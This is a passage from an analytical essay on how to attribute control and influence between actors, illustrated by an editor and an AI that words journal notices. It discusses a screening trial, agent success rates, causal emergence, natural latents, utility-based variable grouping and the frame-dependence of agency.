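This is probably because screening with AI found more cancers in total. Suppose the two groups were the same size and every missed cancer appeared before the next screening. For every 1,000 cancers in the group without AI, screening found 738 and missed 262. A fall of 12% would leave about 231 missed cancers in the AI group. If those are 19.5% of the total, the total is about 1,180, and screening found about 950 of them. On these assumptions, AI helped find more than 200 extra cancers but prevented only about 30 from appearing between screenings. Some of the others might have appeared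 later, and some might never have caused harm. A single detection rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The trial measured the effect of changing the screening procedure, not how much the AI and the radiologist each contributed to a diagnosis. The 80.5% could come from radiologists who mostly followed the AI or who would have found most of those cancers without it. The 6.7-point difference isn't the AI's share either, because two radiologists read each scan in the comparison group. To calculate a share like those in the ResQu model, researchers would need to record how often the radiologists' decisions differed from what the AI indicated.

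OpenAI's figures for its own research agents have a similar limitation. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

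An overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks people assign. A team that assigned equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks would see a success rate of 52%. If it assigned four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Some of the increase since March could have come from such a change, although the agents may also have become much better at the same work.

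A success rate of 46% does not mean that AI did 46% of the research. Staff chose the tasks and decided what to do with the results, and trivial findings count as much as important ones in the rate. An agent could complete every task it received and still have very little influence over which questions the company investigated.

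## Whether one level of description is privileged

Shares of influence, reward functions and impact penalties all depend on the outcome variable, so a good reason to prefer one level of description would settle many disputes about control. Some researchers prefer the level at which causes are strongest, some look for variables that different observers would share, and some say the right level depends on what a decision-maker wants. Others argue that even whether a situation contains an agent depends on how we describe it.

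### The level at which causes are strongest

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than the fine description it summarises. They called this causal emergence. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains the measure behind it, effective information. Suppose an experimenter sets a system to each of its n states equally often and records which state comes next. The effective information is the mutual information between the two:

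EI = I(state set; next state), where do(state = s) has probability 1/n for every s

The criterion is to prefer the description with the highest effective information. One of Hoel's examples has four states, and each row here gives the probabilities of the next state:

| State set by the experimenter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
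| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Over the whole experiment, each state comes next a quarter of the time, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. If the experimenter chose state 1, 2 or 3, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state remain, and if the choice was state 4, none remains. The average over the four choices is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call the fourth B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is higher than for the four-state description.

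Hoel explains the gain by writing effective information as size times effectiveness. Size is log₂ of the number of states, and effectiveness is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how reliably different causes lead to different effects. The fine description has a size of 2 and an effectiveness of 0.41, while the coarse one has a size of 1 and an effectiveness of 1. Merging states always reduces size, but it can increase effectiveness by a larger factor. Size still matters a lot, since a light switch and a dimmer with 256 settings can both be perfectly effective, but the switch has 1 bit of effective information and the dimmer has 8.

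### How the interventions are weighted

The gain from merging results arises because the experimenter's choices change as well. According to the data-processing inequality, merging cannot add influence by itself. The experimenter chooses state 4 a quarter of the time in the fine experiment, but chooses B, which is the same state, half the time in the coarse one.

Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the argument depends entirely on this change. If we keep the original frequencies, the experimenter chooses A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter, and the coarse description has 0.81 bits, the same as the fine one. Aaronson gives a similar example with eight states, where the first seven lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. Merging the first seven raises effective information from 0.54 bits to 1, but only because the eighth state's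 weight rises from one-eighth to one-half.

Hoel's defence of equal weights is reasonable, but it shows only that one alternative is impractical. If a coarse state's weight depended on how many fine states it contained, we would have to count atoms to measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports that critics see no empirical basis for preferring equal weights to other weights. Actors like the editor also take each action with some real frequency, and weighting by those frequencies can give them far less influence than equal weights suggest.

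Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to a second kind of averaging. Hoel defines an intervention on a coarse state as an equal mixture of interventions on the fine states inside it. This gives every coarse intervention a single set of probabilities, even if the fine interventions have very different effects, which is why total cholesterol was ambiguous.

Suppose that state 3 of the four-state system now leads to state 4 with a probability of 30% and otherwise to states 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Setting the system to A then leads to B with a probability of 0%, 0% or 30%, depending on whether the experimenter uses state 1, 2 or 3. Hoel's definition replaces these with their average, 10%. The coarse description still scores higher, at 0.76 bits against 0.69, so the criterion selects a variable whose effect is ambiguous.

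A reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's draft replied that merging states with opposite effects should lower the score, so the criterion should reject the worst cases. It does here, but the coarse description keeps its advantage until state 3 leads to state 4 about 42% of the time.

*Causal Emergence* also shows that merging stages before following a process over time can give a different result from merging them afterwards. Suppose a notice spends one day as a draft and one day with a checker before publication. If we merge "draft" and "with checker" into "unpublished", and assume an even mixture of the two, an unpublished notice has a 50% chance of being published by the next day. Applying that figure twice gives a 75% chance within two days. If we instead follow the detailed stages for two days and then merge them, every notice is published. The paper attributes both problems to averaging and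 to a distribution of interventions "extraneous to the system under investigation".

### From the most information to the highest share

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that the theory should not rely on equal weights. The revision also discards coarse descriptions that are inconsistent with the fine system's behaviour over time. It starts from two properties of a cause: sufficiency, the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity, which is 1 minus the probability of the effect without it. Their counterparts for a whole system are determinism, which is high when each cause has a predictable effect, and specificity, which is high when different causes have different effects. The new score is

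determinism + specificity − 1

where determinism is 1 − H(effect | cause)/log₂ n and specificity is H(effect)/log₂ n. Substituting these shows that the score equals I(cause; effect)/log₂ n. It is the old measure without the factor for size.

This is one answer to Aaronson's objection. With the original frequencies, merging the first three states of the original four-state system leaves the information at 0.81 bits. The score is that information divided by log₂ n, so it rises from 0.41 to 0.81 because log₂ n falls from 2 to 1. The editor's share rose from 25% to 100% for a similar reason when we replaced the exact text with the verdict. Hoel's new score is much like a share of influence, so a higher score at a coarse level does not mean that anyone has more influence there.

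The revision also drops the idea of a single best level. A computer operates at the level of its circuits, its machine code and its applications, and Hoel sees no reason why only one of these should count. He instead takes a path of successively coarser descriptions and assigns each level the gain in score at that step. For people who need one level, Hoel suggests the description with the highest score or, in a tie, the one with the least merging.

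We can apply both versions to rival actors, though Hoel doesn't, by treating the sixteen pairs of choices at the journal as causes and the sixteen texts as effects. Each pair produces its own text, so the exact text has 4 bits of effective information and the maximum score of 1. Under both versions, the exact text is therefore the privileged level of description. The AI has three times as much influence over it as the editor, but neither can ensure it.

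The two versions come apart if the server is unreliable. Suppose that it ignores the AI's choice one time in five and prints a wording at random:

| Description | Effective information (bits) | Revised score | Editor's influence (bits) | AI's influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 2.84 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.84 |
| Verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wording | 1.84 | 0.61 | 0 | 1.84 |

The original criterion still selects the exact text, where the AI has more influence. Hoel's rule for picking one level now selects the verdict, which the editor controls completely. The rule would select the verdict even if the fault affected only one notice in a million, because any randomness in the wording pushes the exact text's score below 1. A negligible fault would change the answer from mostly the AI to entirely the editor. Hoel suggests ignoring gains below a small threshold, which would prevent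 this, but someone has to choose the threshold.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later versions of the theory that also require coarse states to predict the fine ones with a specified accuracy. That requirement could rule out the verdict, because knowing the verdict lets us guess the exact text only one time in eight. Whether it does depends on the accuracy that someone chooses to require.

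All versions also need a finest level to start from. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) calls the theory "scale-relative" because this starting level need not be the most fundamental one in physics. We can use the theory to compare descriptions of the sixteen texts, but not to decide whether to begin with sixteen texts or with texts on particular servers. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) proposes judging a scale by how well it allows active control, which is closer to the question about the journal. With two actors, though, the answer depends on whose control we mean.

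Even where a coarse level clearly scores higher, it may not have extra causal power. According to the 2023 survey, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst concluded that Hoel's coarse causes provide better explanations, not "genuinely novel causal powers". The Cartesian frames support this conclusion, since coarsening a frame never lets an actor ensure a set of results that it could not ensure before.

### Variables that different observers share

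John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that some ways of summarising the world are so useful that a wide variety of minds will adopt them. If the verdict were one of these summaries and the wording were not, we might have a reason to judge control by the verdict.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result of this kind. Two observers, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observable things, X₁ and X₂. They may explain what they see with different latent variables, which are variables that they infer instead of observing directly. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

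- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature is an example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, an observer can estimate the temperature accurately from any sizeable region. Once the observer knows the temperature, the detailed state of one region reveals almost nothing more about a distant one.

The main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" direction holds because Bob's variable must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's variable, so Bob's variable must determine it too.

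For the other direction, X₁ and X₂ each satisfy mediation, because once one is known, the other adds no information about it. Bob might use either one as his variable, so Alice's guarantee requires that each alone determine hers, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers use natural latents, each can translate the other's variable exactly.

The theorem also covers cases that satisfy its conditions only approximately, as real cases usually do. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and each possible bias is equally likely. The two batches will usually have the same majority result. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

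The guarantee is weaker if the observers' predictions are similar but not identical. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One observer is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a tiny probability, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either observer's mind. Yet the first observer's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message, while the second's contains nothing. The post also gives a general bound for latents constructed in one particular way, but it gets worse as the number of observed variables grows.

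A natural latent also depends on which two things we observe. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss rival actors, but two versions of the journal example show why this matters. In the first, the journal sends one letter to the author and another to the referee, and the AI words each one separately. Each letter reveals the verdict, and the letters have nothing else in common. The verdict is therefore a natural latent, and the editor controls it.

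In the second version, the AI picks one wording a day and uses it in every letter. When we compare letters to two authors whose papers the editor judged independently, we can learn the wording from either letter, and the letters have nothing else in common. The natural latent is therefore now the wording, which the AI controls. The theorem holds in both versions, but it doesn't determine which pair of letters to compare. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂.

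The redundancy condition can also exclude the result that matters most. Suppose the AI inserts a false accusation of plagiarism into one author's letter. The accusation can't be inferred from the referee's letter, so no natural latent between the two letters includes it. The author would still want to know who controlled whether it appeared.

*Abstractions are not Natural* gives reasons to doubt that observers with different aims would converge on the same abstractions at all. In its example, two programs play a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. Both see the whole grid, can change the colour of any square and have limited memory. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for black squares in the middle and white squares around the edge. The first program would probably learn to distinguish top from bottom,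 and the second to distinguish middle from edge.

A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that it is about systems with fairly general abilities. On this view, an environment contains a definite set of natural abstractions, and a narrow system will use only some of them while a more capable one can pick up the rest as needed. The reply is plausible, but it weakens the case for using shared variables to choose a level of description. A capable observer of the journal would understand both the verdict and the wording, and would still have to decide which to use when judging control.

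Shared variables are more useful for writing rules. If a contract makes the editor responsible for "the verdict", both parties need to mean the same thing by that phrase, and a natural latent gives some assurance that they can.

### Results that are equally useful

A decision-maker's purposes can distinguish between results that every observer understands. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, criticise the matching rules that Chalupka and colleagues use for grouping causes and effects, because those rules consider only probabilities. Their example is an invented table of how smoking affects the age at which people die:

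| | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% |
| Smokes another brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% |
| Doesn't smoke | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% |

Death before 50 and death at 90 or later are equally likely in each row, so the matching rule for effects puts them in the same cell. The rule for causes keeps the two kinds of smoker separate because their probabilities differ slightly, although the difference would rarely matter.

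Kinney and Watson's alternative uses the value that a decision-maker places on each combination of cause and effect:

| | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | −950 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 2,150 |
| Smokes another brand | −990 | 1,050 | 2,050 | 2,145 |
| Doesn't smoke | −1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,050 |

Two effects can be merged only if they have the same utility under every cause. No two of the four ages meet this condition, so all four remain separate. Two causes can be merged if both give the highest expected utility available, or if neither does. The expected utilities are about 1,772 for Marlboro, 1,729 for another brand and 1,947 for not smoking, so the two brands merge into one inferior option.

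The rule for causes is crude because it never leaves more than two categories, the best choices and everything else. If the table included a poison that killed almost everyone before 50, the rule would put it in the same category as smoking. That is harmless for someone who will always take the best option, but not for someone who can't quit smoking and is considering a less harmful alternative.

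The rule for effects fixes an obvious fault, since hardly anyone would regard dying young and dying very old as the same result. But there is also a reason to merge them. In this table, an early death and a very late one are always equally likely, so smoking never changes the odds between them. The original rule correctly shows that a smoker's choice has no control over that distinction, while Kinney and Watson's rule shows that the distinction matters to the smoker. Both rules are needed, the original to find out what a choice can affect and Kinney and Watson's to find out what is worth asking about.

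The second rule does not use probabilities, so it can keep distinctions that no actor can influence. For example, an author might care whether a rejection arrives before or after a holiday, even if the delivery date is random. Adding that difference to the outcome variable would lower both actors' shares at the journal. The rule also requires exactly equal utilities, which are rare. In practice, Kinney and Watson's algorithm groups similar utilities, so someone has to decide how similar they must be.

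### When several parties are affected

Kinney and Watson consider one decision-maker at a time. At the journal, suppose the author cares only about the verdict, while the publisher cares only about tone because cold notices provoke complaints. The relevant outcome variable is then the verdict for the author and the tone for the publisher. Since the editor controls the verdict and the AI controls the tone, the author and publisher can both apply the rule correctly and name different controllers.

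We might add the author's and the publisher's utilities together. If an approval is worth 10 to the author and a warm notice is worth 10 to the publisher, a cool approval and a warm rejection both total 10, so the rule would merge them, leaving three cells with totals of 0, 10 and 20. If the editor approves half of all submissions and the AI picks warm and cool wordings equally often, this variable has 1.5 bits of entropy, and the editor and the AI each have 0.5 bits of influence, or a share of 33%.

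If an approval were worth 11 instead, the totals would be 0, 10, 11 and 21. Because all four totals would differ, each actor's share would rise to 50%. A slight change in how much the author values approval would change both shares, although neither the editor nor the AI had acted differently.

The three-cell variable is the same count of friendly choices that failed the test of causal consistency. We can't tell from a notice's total of 10 whether the author was happy and the publisher annoyed or the reverse.

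A safer rule would merge two results only if every affected party regards them as equally good. For the author and the publisher, the outcome variable would then be the combination of verdict and tone, and we wouldn't have to compare one party's gains with another's. But each new party can add distinctions. If a copy-editor has a separate preference for each of the eight wordings, the outcome variable becomes the exact text. The editor's share then falls from 50% to 25%, and the AI's rises from 50% to 75%, because the rule now includes one more person's preferences.

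In many disputes, the parties can each get a correct answer without a combined variable or an agreed measure of control. An author who wants to appeal a rejection needs to know who can change the verdict, while a publisher who wants fewer complaints needs to know who can change the tone.

### Whether agents depend on the description

So far, we have assumed that the editor and the AI are agents and looked for the right description of their results. Some researchers argue that whether an agent exists also depends on the description. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2023) define an agent roughly as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. They add that whether we find one depends on the variables in our causal model, which they call the "frame".

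For example, suppose the journal's AI learned during training to choose wordings that draw few complaints, and warm notices draw the fewest. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether it would stop choosing warm notices if readers disliked them. If our variables include the training process, it would stop, because training would have taught it something else, so it counts as an agent. If our variables include only the finished AI's wordings and the complaints that follow, it may keep choosing warm notices because it no longer learns, so on this description it doesn't count as an agent.

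*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the claim to everything that makes a system an agent. It starts from a definition with four conditions and argues that we can't apply any of them without first making a choice:

| Condition for agency | What we must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | A boundary | A stick in someone's hand may or may not count as part of the person |
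| It is the source of its own actions | A set of causal variables | A wrecking ball knocks down a wall, but we could describe falling as the wall's action |
| It has a goal | A test for meaningful goals | A thermostat stuck at 20°C could have the goal of keeping a room at 20°C |
| It adapts to what it encounters | A standard for adaptation | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes |

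The third condition is especially hard to apply from behaviour alone. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that is always zero, since an agent with that reward has no reason to prefer one action to another. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

The paper concludes that agency depends on the frame because each of agency's four conditions does, but this inference needs one more step. Suppose a rock counted as separate from its surroundings only in some frames and as having a goal only in others. If the rock didn't meet all four conditions in any single frame, it would not be an agent in any frame, so its lack of agency would not depend on the frame. To show that a system's agency depends on the frame, we need one reasonable frame in which it meets every condition and another in which it fails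 at least one. The paper calls its argument purely philosophical and leaves a formal proof for later work.

A more serious problem is that the paper calls these choices "arbitrary". Its examples show that we have to choose, but not that every choice is equally good. Treating a chess program as trying to win helps us predict its moves even if we know nothing about its code, whereas treating a rolling rock as trying to reach the bottom of a hill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. The paper itself mentions usefulness, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as one possible basis for choosing a frame, and it calls for research on which principles are defensible.

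Facts about control can also be objective even though they are relative to a choice of variables. Once people agree on the variables and how to set and measure them, the result of an intervention doesn't depend on who carries it out. An author who resents the editor and a colleague who admires the editor will both find that changing the editor's decision changes the verdict but changing the AI's wording doesn't.

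That agreement requires more than using the same words. The editor might count "accept after revisions" as an approval while the publisher's database records it as a rejection. The editor and the publisher would then be measuring two variables under one name, and their disagreement about the approval rate would not be about causation.

### Relative answers and arbitrary ones

An answer can be relative without being arbitrary. Whether a traveller can reach a town within an hour depends on whether they walk or drive, but a traveller without a car has no reason to care about the driving time.

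Questions about control work the same way. "Who controlled the notice?" is incomplete, but an author's reason for asking usually shows which outcome is meant. If authors want a different decision, they are asking about the verdict. If they want an apology for a rude letter, they are asking about the wording. If they want to know whether one party could have produced the letter alone, they are asking about the exact text, and neither party could have. All three answers are true, but someone who gave the third in reply to the first question would have misunderstood it.

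People can still choose a question for their own benefit. A software supplier facing a complaint about an offensive letter could truthfully say that its AI had no control over the verdict. The reply would be misleading because the complaint was about the wording. That explanation doesn't require claiming that wording is a more fundamental level of description than verdicts.

Sometimes several descriptions serve the purpose equally well. Suppose the journal wants to divide a prize between the editor and the AI's developers according to influence over the exact text. In the earlier case of wordings that differ only by a comma, the AI's share is 75% or 67%, depending on whether the comma counts. If nobody has a reason to care about the comma, the choice between the figures is arbitrary. The journal could report a range of 67% to 75%, or agree on a rule about punctuation before anyone calculates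 the shares.
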